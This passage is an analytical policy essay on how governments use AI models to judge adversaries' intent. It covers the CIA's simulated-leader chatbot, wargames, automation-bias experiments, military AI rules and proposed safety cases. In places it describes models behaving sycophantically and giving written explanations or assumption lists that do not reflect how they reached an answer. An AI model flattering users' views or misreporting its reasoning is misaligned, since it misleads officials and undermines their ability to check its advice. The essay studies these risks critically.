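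To learn about judgements of intent, the researchers would have to ask the model playing Red, on every turn, for probabilities of Blue's next move before it chose its own. Blue would be a program with a known strategy, and different versions would back down under pressure, bluff or fight. Because Red's early choices might change how Blue behaved, the cleanest comparison would use recorded openings in which both sides made the same moves and only Red's goal differed. If Red's forecasts stayed the same while its moves became more violent, the goal would have changed only how much risk it took. If Red instead gave higher probabilities that Blue would yield, the goal would have distorted its judgement of Blue's intent.

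## How are governments using AI to read adversaries, and how does its advice affect people?

Governments use language models in intelligence work but have published very little about using them to judge an adversary's intent. The CIA has disclosed one tool that simulates foreign leaders, and there appears to be no public test of its accuracy. In experiments, wrong AI advice misled some people, and military cadets resisted it better than other young adults did. But those experiments used a task with a checkable answer, and judgments about an adversary's intent can seldom be checked.

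### What is publicly known

Over two years, the CIA developed a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The main account of it is a New York Times article from January 2025, reprinted in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, said the agency had put the app into production quickly and cheaply. It helps the teams who write profiles of foreign leaders from spies' reports and public information.

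Nover reports in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA gave no other details, such as what technology it used or how it protected the conversations. Depond writes in *With AI, the CIA creates doubles of foreign leaders* that the avatars draw on public data and the agency's own intelligence. That is plausible, but the New York Times article doesn't mention the chatbot's sources. The CIA does not appear to have published any update since.

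American intelligence agencies have committed to much wider use of AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered them to buy and deploy it faster. The CIA has reorganised its technology offices, and the National Security Agency planned a new centre for AI. None of this shows whether analysts rely on models to judge intent. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency would take "smart risks" and "course correct" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). That approach suits software whose failures show up quickly, but misjudgements of intent are often slow to appear.

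The best-known military uses of AI are in targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that American forces relied heavily on a system called Maven to speed up targeting in the war with Iran. Such a system can help find a missile launcher, but it doesn't show whether the other side plans to fire.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, sought an "algorithmic theory of mind" in *Kallisti* (2025), a call for proposals. It would model what an adversary believes about its situation, which risks and rewards it sees, and which strategies it uses. The programme was first called Theory of Mind, according to The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025). Officials would use the results to choose ways to deter adversaries or offer them incentives, according to Keller's *Wanted* (2025).

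DARPA planned 30 months of work in three stages, and teams had to meet targets at each stage to continue. If the work began in mid-2025, it should finish around the end of 2027. DARPA does not appear to have announced the contractors or any results. GovernmentContracts.us lists the call as inactive since May 2025, but that was its scheduled archive date, so the listing does not suggest that DARPA cancelled the programme.

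Three other sources do not show that governments are using AI to read adversaries. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, only proposes using AI to check whether human sources are genuine. CoVar (2026), a defence contractor, announced a DARPA award to study how decision-makers' personal characteristics affect their behaviour. CoVar says the goal is to improve decision-making and trust, and does not present the work as a way to predict adversaries. Garely, writing in *The Spectator*, discusses a claim that Chinese intelligence has a programme of "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. The claim is unconfirmed, although American academics have built something similar.

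### What can a simulated leader show?

*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, a 2025 paper, describes language models that could consult databases of tweets from the official accounts of members of Congress. According to Garely, the models wrote tweets that were hard to tell from the members' own, and the researchers also used the models to predict votes.

Other researchers have compared simulated officials with real decisions. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models predict how individual members would vote and found that the predictions leaned towards the centre-left. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) simulated each member of the committee that sets American interest rates, combined their views and compared the result with the committee's actual decisions.

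These tests were possible because legislators and central bankers vote often and in public. Foreign leaders make few decisions about war, and they make them in secret. Simulations of individuals make many errors even when built from detailed questionnaires, which foreign leaders won't fill in for an intelligence agency. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), simulations of ordinary people, each built from that person's answers to about 500 questions, predicted further answers with about 72% accuracy. People who answered the same questions twice matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, so the simulations came fairly close to what was achievable.

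An agency has to work from the leader's public words and its analysts' assumptions. Suppose Arden's president has said in twenty speeches that Arden will fight. He would give those speeches whether he was sincere or bluffing, so a simulation built from them will produce the same promise in either case. If Belmark's analysts add a profile describing him as a man who never backs down, the simulation will return their opinion in a convincing first-person voice, with reasons. The analysts will have learned nothing new about him, but they may feel as if they have. A simulation of Khrushchev built from the CIA's files in September 1962 would probably have produced very persuasive reasons why he would never put missiles in Cuba.

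The wargame in which NSI had ChatGPT play Russia shows how instructions can shape an imitation. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Four experts on Russia and the participating officers reviewed ChatGPT's play and recognised its mix of legal claims, deniable operations and pressure short of war as typically Russian. But ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat or a sharply disproportionate move, and the experts thought the real Kremlin was more volatile and more willing to gamble. NSI says this caution likely came from both its prompt, which penalised escalation and included nothing about Vladimir Putin's personal tolerance for risk, and a general tendency of language models to produce measured answers.

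NSI recommends adding a profile of the leader that covers sensitivity to humiliation and willingness to take risks. This might well make the imitation more accurate, but it would also make it behave more as the experts already believe Putin behaves, so their approval of the new version would be weak evidence of its accuracy. The evidence lacks a comparison between the imitation's behaviour and what the leader later does. In *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior* (2026), the researcher Volkova calls the validation of models of human behaviour "totally understudied".

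The choice of language model matters too. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes wargames that the CIA ran with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm it helped to found. Some of the games included characters based on historical foreign leaders, with descriptions drawn from sites such as Wikipedia. When the researchers used Mistral 7B, a small model, characters often leaned towards negotiation even when this contradicted their descriptions. An analyst could mistake the model's bias towards negotiation for moderation in the leader.

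A simulated leader can still help analysts work out what their own assumptions imply. Belmark could build one version of Arden's president who fears an attack and another who sees a chance to expand, then ask both how they would respond if Belmark withdrew its troops. Any differences between the answers would show analysts what evidence to look for, but not which version matched the real president.

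### Who follows wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice. Both errors can lead to deaths. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automatic identification errors contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although, by their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

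Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds, then ten test rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most test rounds, they gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told participants that the recommendation came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

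Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that included a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

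Changing an answer can be reasonable, though. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice. A more useful measure is how often the changes were improvements. Among people with low practice scores, about half of the changes were corrections for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot.

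Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Every row of the table except the first covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
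| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right, share of all AI-advised rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but did not test this. The cadets also all attended an American academy and took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common.

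Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, but many of the people it counts as rejecting correct advice had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. The count of 516 rounds for the cadets is almost exactly what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. Cadets would have been miscounted this way more often, since they were more accurate to begin with. The paper's conclusion that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did is therefore doubtful, because the similar percentages could hide a real difference.

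Judging intent is more like the harder rounds that Kahn and colleagues left out of this analysis, in which participants couldn't check the advice. A 2016 review that they cite also found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. So if a model correctly predicts "no attack" every week for two years, officials may be least inclined to question it in the week when it is wrong.

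Brennan and colleagues ran a small test that was closer to intelligence work. In April 2025, six players used AI assistants to plan a response to an invented geopolitical crisis. All who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters (with six players, this must mean three out of four people) said that it had helped. The survey measured their impressions, and nobody checked whether AI improved their decisions. Only one player, who had the most experience of writing prompts, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning.

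### An adviser that agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person using it. Training on human ratings can encourage it, because people often prefer answers that support what they already think. Suppose one analyst in Belmark asks a sycophantic model why Arden is bluffing, and a colleague asks it why Arden is serious. Each gets a well-argued case for the view their question assumes and becomes more confident, although they can't both be right.

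Neither aircraft experiment could detect sycophancy, because the advice did not depend on the participant's first answer. The researchers also looked for changed answers, whereas sycophantic advice makes people surer of the answer they already gave. Measuring this effect would require asking participants for a probability before and after the advice, and showing the adviser their first answer in only half of the cases. No published experiment appears to have done this with officials judging an adversary. An agency could at least test its own model easily by submitting the same dossier twice, once from a user who says that Arden is bluffing and once from a user who says the opposite.

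Officials may also choose an AI adviser that suits their views. Brennan and colleagues let players pick from six assistants, including a "Pacifist" and an "Aggressor", and saw considerable value in offering the choice. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it supplied a detailed list of aggressive strategies. Such a list is useful to someone who wants to see the full range of options, but an official who already favours force could consult only the Aggressor and mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

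### One opinion counted several times

Agreement between agencies normally makes a judgement more believable because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, but this doesn't hold if they all consulted the same model. Blaze Media's *CIA to develop ChatGPT-style AI tool to aid intelligence analysis* relays a Bloomberg report that the CIA planned to offer one tool to all 18 American intelligence agencies. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* notes that OpenAI had announced a version of ChatGPT for use across government, and warns that biases in such models could mislead national security leaders.

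Belmark's analyst gives Arden's threat a 30% chance of being sincere. Suppose three agencies then report that it is sincere, and each report is three times as likely if the threat is sincere as if it is a bluff. If the reports are independent, the odds that the threat is sincere rise from 3/7 to 3/7 × 3³, or about 11.6, which is a probability of 92%. If all three agencies put the same documents into the same model and passed on its answer, their reports should count as one. The odds then rise only to 3/7 × 3, or about 1.3, which is a probability of 56%, so treating the reports as independent would overstate the probability by 36 percentage points. A leader who hears three agencies agree couldn't tell which case applied unless the agencies disclosed how they reached their judgements.

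Real cases would usually fall in between, since agencies hold different secrets and their analysts can overrule the model. Analysts also shared sources and assumptions long before AI, as they did over Cuba. Using different models would only partly help, because companies train them on much of the same text. Having each agency record its own estimate before consulting a model would be more informative. If the agencies disagreed at first and converged afterwards, their agreement would largely reflect the model's influence.

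### An adviser that argues the adversary's side

AI could also reduce human error. An analyst who has followed Arden for ten years may find it hard to abandon a theory, and junior colleagues may hesitate to challenge it for fear of hurting their careers. A model can argue Arden's side on every report, for example by listing innocent explanations for a troop movement. Instructing the model to disagree should also counteract some of its sycophancy.

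NSI's wargame offers some support. When Norway tried to board the drilling platform, ChatGPT, playing Russia, responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on some oil exports and staged video presenting the boarding as aggression. Some officers wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. ChatGPT also invented a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a maritime safety treaty as its basis. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones, but the officers still had to debate how to answer a claim that sounded plausible. In the CIA's game with In-Q-Tel, three-quarters of those who answered the survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered.

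This is evidence that models can raise new possibilities, but neither exercise tested whether people judged an adversary more accurately as a result. A persuasive model can also talk people out of correct views. Suppose analysts are right in 70 of 100 cases, and a model argues against them every time. If it changes their minds in 30% of the cases where they are wrong and 10% of those where they are right, it corrects 9 errors and causes 7, leaving 72 right. If it changes their minds in 15% of the cases where they are right, the total drops to about 68. To improve accuracy here, the model has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to change the analysts' minds when they are wrong as when they are right, and that threshold is higher for more accurate analysts.

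Researchers could measure those rates with recorded games in which they know the opponent's strategy. They would randomly assign officers to work alone, with a model that gives its own estimate, or with one that argues the other side, then compare the officers' Brier scores. No published study appears to have done this for judgements of intent.

A model could search years of an agency's reports for predictions with a deadline and compare each with what happened, which would not require it to persuade anyone. Most intelligence organisations do not do this work. Vague wording makes it difficult. If the model has information that Arden invaded, it may interpret "a serious possibility" as a stronger prediction of invasion than the writer intended. Analysts could avoid this by recording a probability with each forecast, so that the model only has to look up the outcome.

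## What rules cover AI advice in war and crisis decisions?

Most rules on military AI concern machines that fire weapons or carry out orders. If a leader orders a strike because of a model's false warning of an attack, a human has still made the decision, so these rules would not prevent it. A few texts also cover the information behind a decision to use nuclear weapons, but they are mostly political promises that no court or inspector enforces. The most detailed rules for advice about an adversary's intent are the standards for American intelligence reports, which were written with human authors in mind.

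### Rules for AI that acts

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

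The statement is one sentence in a meeting summary. It doesn't define human control or provide a way to check compliance. Suppose a model mistakes a Chinese exercise for preparations to attack, and an American president launches missiles because of it. A human would have controlled that decision, even though the reason for it came from a machine. The two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. That could cover advice, but it is so vague that no action would clearly violate it.

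In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also focused on what happens after the president decides. The act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023 as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It covers weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that estimates a rival's intent.

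More recent American policy has favoured speed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies allow any lawful use. A public dispute followed in February with Anthropic, which refused to drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Neither ban would have stopped an official from asking Claude whether a foreign leader was bluffing.

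On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that he hopes to include in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, covering control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. The announcement contains nothing about military or intelligence advice.

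His first guardrail would still be hard for such advice to meet, because people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Belmark's officials usually couldn't tell that a model had misjudged Arden until Arden acted. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

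### Rules that reach advice

Some texts also cover how a leader reaches a decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed similar wording at a September 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

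The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and assessments of an adversary. But the promise only requires human involvement. It doesn't exclude AI or require anyone to check its accuracy, so an officer who reads a model's estimate aloud to the president counts as human involvement.

Support for the summits' declarations has since weakened. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

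In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, and those uses could include advice. A year later, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, though the United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments.

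The most specific rule on AI advice came from the Biden administration, which in October 2024 prohibited national security agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they warned readers. The word "solely" left a large gap, since an analyst who added a paragraph to a model's draft could argue that the warning was unnecessary. President Trump issued a memorandum on faster AI adoption in June 2026, so the prohibition may no longer apply.

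### Could a model meet the standards for intelligence reports?

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, requires them to follow its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to a paper from NIU, the agencies' own university, Congress demanded such standards in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

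The directive never mentions AI, but it applies to each analytic product, whether a person or a model drafted it. An agency that publishes a model's estimate of Arden's intent must therefore meet the same standards as for an analyst's estimate. The directive doesn't cover a White House aide who asks a chatbot directly.

Some of the standards suit a language model well. Reports must consider other plausible explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. A model can produce a dozen explanations for a troop movement in seconds. It can also put the main message first and use the approved terms for probability, which cover seven bands, including "unlikely" for 20–45%, "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. Belmark's analyst gives a 30% chance that Arden's threat is sincere, which would count as "unlikely".

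It is easier for a model to pick the directive's term for a probability than to estimate the probability correctly. In the poker experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model's estimates for the same situation ranged from 10% to 90%. Under the directive, those estimates would read "very unlikely" and "very likely", and a report based on one run would not show the disagreement. NIU found inconsistency among human analysts too, because the directive did not define confidence levels such as "high confidence" and agencies used them differently.

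Sourcing is harder for a model. Analysts must identify the sources behind a judgement and describe anything that affects their quality, including possible deception. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements*, strongly encourages them to add a summary of their sources' overall quality. A model can cite the documents an analyst gives it, but its estimate also depends on its training text. It can't reliably trace which passages shaped its view of Arden or whether Arden planted some of them. It can still write a convincing source summary, but that summary may have little to do with how it reached the estimate.

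The same problem affects the requirement to separate evidence from assumptions. Analysts must state any assumption a judgement depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In September 1962, one such assumption was that Moscow understood how Americans felt about Cuba. A model asked for its assumptions will supply a sensible list, but the items may not have affected its answer. An analyst can check by reversing one assumption in the prompt and asking the question many times. If the model lists "Arden's army is ready to fight" as crucial but gives the same probability when told the army is not ready, the list is wrong about what the answer depends on.

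Reports must also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones and what new information or reasoning led to the change. Suppose a model rates an attack by Arden "unlikely" on Monday and "likely" on Friday. The change may be due to new evidence, a reworded question, random variation or an update by the company that runs the model. To tell these causes apart, the analyst needs a record of Monday's prompt and access to Monday's version of the model.

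Finally, the standards forbid analysts from shaping a judgement to suit a policy preference. A sycophantic model can break that rule without anyone intending it if the official's question reveals their preference.

A report can follow the standards and still be wrong, because most of the standards concern how analysts reason and present their work. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) questioned whether the scale ODNI uses to grade reports is reliable or valid. Language models may expose this weakness, because they are very good at producing text that looks well reasoned.

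### Is a human decision-maker a sufficient safeguard?

Governments that promise human control often treat it as an answer to the risk of bad AI advice too. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model only advises, and a person decides.
2. That person can recognise bad advice.
3. The person has time to do so.
4. The person can still see important facts and options that the model left out.
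5. Bad advice will therefore seldom lead to a bad decision.

Humans will probably still make the decisions about nuclear weapons. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach expects the final say to remain mostly with humans because large nuclear states fear losing control. He adds that it is just as important to find out where AI might influence the people making those decisions.

The claim that people can recognise bad advice has some historical support. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. But Petrov had independent reasons to doubt the report. He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. A leader whose model reports that Arden is bluffing may have no comparable reasons for doubt, since radar cannot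 show whether a country is bluffing. The leader also cannot rely on the model's written explanation, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The president may also have only minutes to decide once officers have detected and confirmed a launch. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. In Payne's simulated crises, some of the worst misreadings came in games with deadlines, so a model's advice may be least accurate when people have little time to check it.

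The weakest part of the argument is probably its assumption that people can see what a model left out. Suppose a model reads 400 reports on Arden and gives Belmark's leader a one-page summary with three options. If the summary omits a report that Arden's troops have no fuel, the leader won't know to ask about it. The model may also have already made the most important judgement, that the threat is sincere, and left the leader to choose freely among three options that all involve force.

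Keeping a leader in the loop can provide much less protection against a model's errors if the leader sees only the model's summary. Suppose the model misses 10% of coming attacks and the leader, working from separate reports, would miss 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 2% of attacks. If the leader sees only the model's summary, both miss about 10%, because the leader has no separate information to check it against.

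Rivera and colleagues warned that officials might follow a model's advice with little deliberation, which would in effect leave the decision to the model. Human control is still worth having because it prevents software from launching a weapon by itself and keeps someone accountable for the decision. But it protects against bad advice only when the person has independent information and enough time to use it. A rule covering AI advice would have to guarantee that officials have that information and time.

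### Wargames and the demand for a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power can't wait for accidents to find out whether a design is safe, so they often write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. A safety case is auditable if outsiders can check the evidence and follow each step.

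In *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and argued that AI's growing ability to influence large decisions called for more research into its safety. Two of them, Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl, went further in 2026, arguing that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case.

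One failure they warn about is "decision laundering". By analogy with money laundering, the phrase suggests passing somebody's preference through a game so that it looks like analysis. Suppose Belmark's defence minister wants to send in troops and has a model play the role of Arden in ten games. Even if the model backs down in only 20% of games on average, there is an 89% chance that it will do so at least once in ten (1 − 0.8^10). The minister can then show the cabinet a game in which Arden retreats and leave out the rest.

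A complete record would expose this. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper on language models that look for hazards in engineering designs, proposes a record that could be adapted. It calls for a log entry every time a tool uses a model, and a file for each run listing the inputs, the settings and the exact version of the model. An auditor with such a record could see all ten of the minister's games and any changes to the prompts between them.

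A safety case must prove different things depending on how officials want to use a wargame. In NSI's wargame, experts found ChatGPT's tactics typically Russian, which is useful evidence that the game gives officers practice in responding to such tactics. It is not evidence that the real Russia would avoid nuclear threats, because the prompt penalised escalation. Officials who used the game to plan for a real crisis would need evidence that does not yet exist.

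This lack of evidence is common. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers and other records on AI and related subjects and found only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. They screened mostly by title and abstract, and their search would not have found classified tests. Even so, a government building a safety case from public research would have very little to use.

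Pozniak and Sania also argue that nobody can verify in advance whether a foreign-policy judgement will turn out well, so governments should check the process. They propose dividing the work into small, testable tasks and having humans combine the results. For Arden's threat, a model could translate the speech, find earlier threats, and estimate the chance that Arden's troops will move before June. Analysts could check each of these against known answers or later events. People would still have to judge whether Arden means the threat, which is sensible while there is so little evidence that models judge this well. But people could misjudge Arden's intent even if every smaller task were done perfectly.

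### Is this stricter than the standard for human advisers?

Nobody requires a safety case for human advisers. Sherman Kent did not have to prove his office's accuracy before it advised President Kennedy on Cuba. If a government relies on analysts who are right 65% of the time because a model that is right 75% of the time lacks a safety case, the requirement has made its decisions worse.

A rule strict enough to prevent all bad AI advice would also prevent some potential benefits. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes traditional wargames as costly and opaque, and argues that AI could let more people take part and bring a wider range of ideas to foreign policy. Rautenbach notes that decision-support tools could, in theory, reduce human biases in judgement.

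There are still good reasons to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person. Agencies and allied governments that use the same model share its faults. A company can also change a model overnight, while an analyst's habits change slowly enough for colleagues to learn them. Models are also much easier to test, because researchers can put one through a thousand simulated crises in a few days, which they could never do with a human analyst.

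The objection does show that the amount of evidence should depend on the use. Defense One (2025) published a version of this idea for wargames. Its contributors considered AI fairly sound for familiar topics where people can cross-check the results. They saw greater risk in unfamiliar questions, and the greatest in building a new system to explore a problem nobody understands well. By that test, an agency could, with ordinary checks, use a model to search old speeches, but it would need a full safety case before using one to judge whether a nuclear threat was a bluff.

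### What would each safeguard catch?

Governments don't have to choose between a full safety case and no checks at all. The table compares five smaller measures.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored forecast logs | Overconfidence and consistent bias | Wrong judgements of motive | Staff time, and embarrassment over bad scores |
| Labels on AI-written judgements | Several agencies repeating one model's answer | Whether the answer is right | Disputes over how much AI use requires a label |
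| Independent human estimates made first | The model's influence on analysts | Errors that people and models share | Time, especially in a crisis |
| Tests with deadlines and deceptive opponents | Sudden failures under pressure | How a real government will behave | New tests for each version of a model |
| Limits on use in nuclear crises | A launch or alert based on a model's misjudgement | The model's influence before the crisis | Loss of warnings that may be correct |

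An agency could detect severe overconfidence quickly by logging a model's forecasts. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to each of its answers on 20 unrelated questions. If it is well calibrated, there is only about a 1% chance that it will get 14 or fewer right. If its true accuracy is 60%, that chance is about 87%, so an agency that treated 14 or fewer as a warning sign would usually find the problem within 20 forecasts. It would take far longer to find out whether a model can detect rare events such as invasions. The agency would also have to log every forecast automatically, because people choosing which to record might leave out the bad ones.

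Labels are easy to add, but they work only if they show how an analyst used the model. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model corrected the spelling or that it supplied the whole judgement. A more useful label would include the model's name and version and whether the analyst had reached a view before using it. A leader who saw the same model named on three reports would know not to count them as three separate opinions.

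Recording a human estimate first makes such a label possible. It also preserves a second opinion that the model has not influenced, and lets the agency check later whether analysts' estimates improved after they read the model's. This could take just a few minutes, since the analyst only has to write down a probability and the main reason for it. Even that may be too long in a missile alert, so agencies should prepare estimates of the adversary's aims in advance and update them regularly.

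Tests should include an opponent who behaves predictably for a long time and then changes when a deadline or higher stakes make betrayal worthwhile. They should also include the officials, because a test of the model alone would not show whether tired staff had stopped questioning it. League and Dawson call wargames an ideal place to see how decision-making that includes AI performs under stress.

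Limits on AI in nuclear decisions are the hardest to design. A ban on any AI near such a decision would exclude translation and satellite-image analysis, and staff might evade it by using a model earlier in the day. A narrower rule would forbid officials to raise the nuclear alert level or launch weapons because of a model's estimate of intent, unless people working from separate evidence had reached the same conclusion. This might delay a government's response when the model was right. An adversary also couldn't verify compliance, so the rule would do little to reassure anyone abroad. But some delay is justified, because a false belief that a nuclear attack is coming could lead to the worst of the errors discussed here.

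Of the five measures, automatic logs and prior human estimates are the best place to start. They cost little, do not require agreement with other countries, and would give governments the evidence they need to decide whether stricter limits are worthwhile.

### Who answers for a wrong estimate?

A leader who starts a war because of a wrong estimate is responsible for that decision, but the agency that issued the estimate is responsible for the estimate. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the 2004 law required ODNI to make a person or body responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and properly reasoned. The head of each agency must ensure that its reports follow the standards. Analysts who think a report violates these standards can complain within their agency and then to an independent ombuds office at ODNI.

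These rules do not punish analysts for honest mistakes. The standards tell analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, which is sensible because estimates would otherwise be too vague to use. An agency should therefore be held responsible for how it used a model rather than for every wrong answer the model gave.

The complaints process works only if somebody knows there is something to complain about. An analyst who sees a colleague ignore contrary evidence can report it, but if a model leaves that evidence out of a summary, it may be that nobody at the agency knows. Pozniak and Sania point out that governments have security reasons to conceal how they use AI and companies have commercial reasons not to disclose its failures. People in other countries may suffer most from a mistake, yet they usually have no way to hold the government or the company to account.

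A government could close part of this gap by assigning duties before a crisis. The official who approves a model for judging intent would be responsible for ensuring that the tests support that use. The analyst who signs a report would be responsible for checking its sources and assumptions. The company would be held accountable if it concealed known faults or changed the model without notice.

Investigators would then need to reconstruct what happened. After the Cuban missile crisis, the CIA's inspector general could search the reports from Cuba for missed warnings because the agency had kept them. An investigator examining a model's misjudgement would need the prompts, the documents, every answer it gave, and a working copy of the same version. If the company had retired that version, nobody could rerun the question to see whether the warning signs would have changed its answer.
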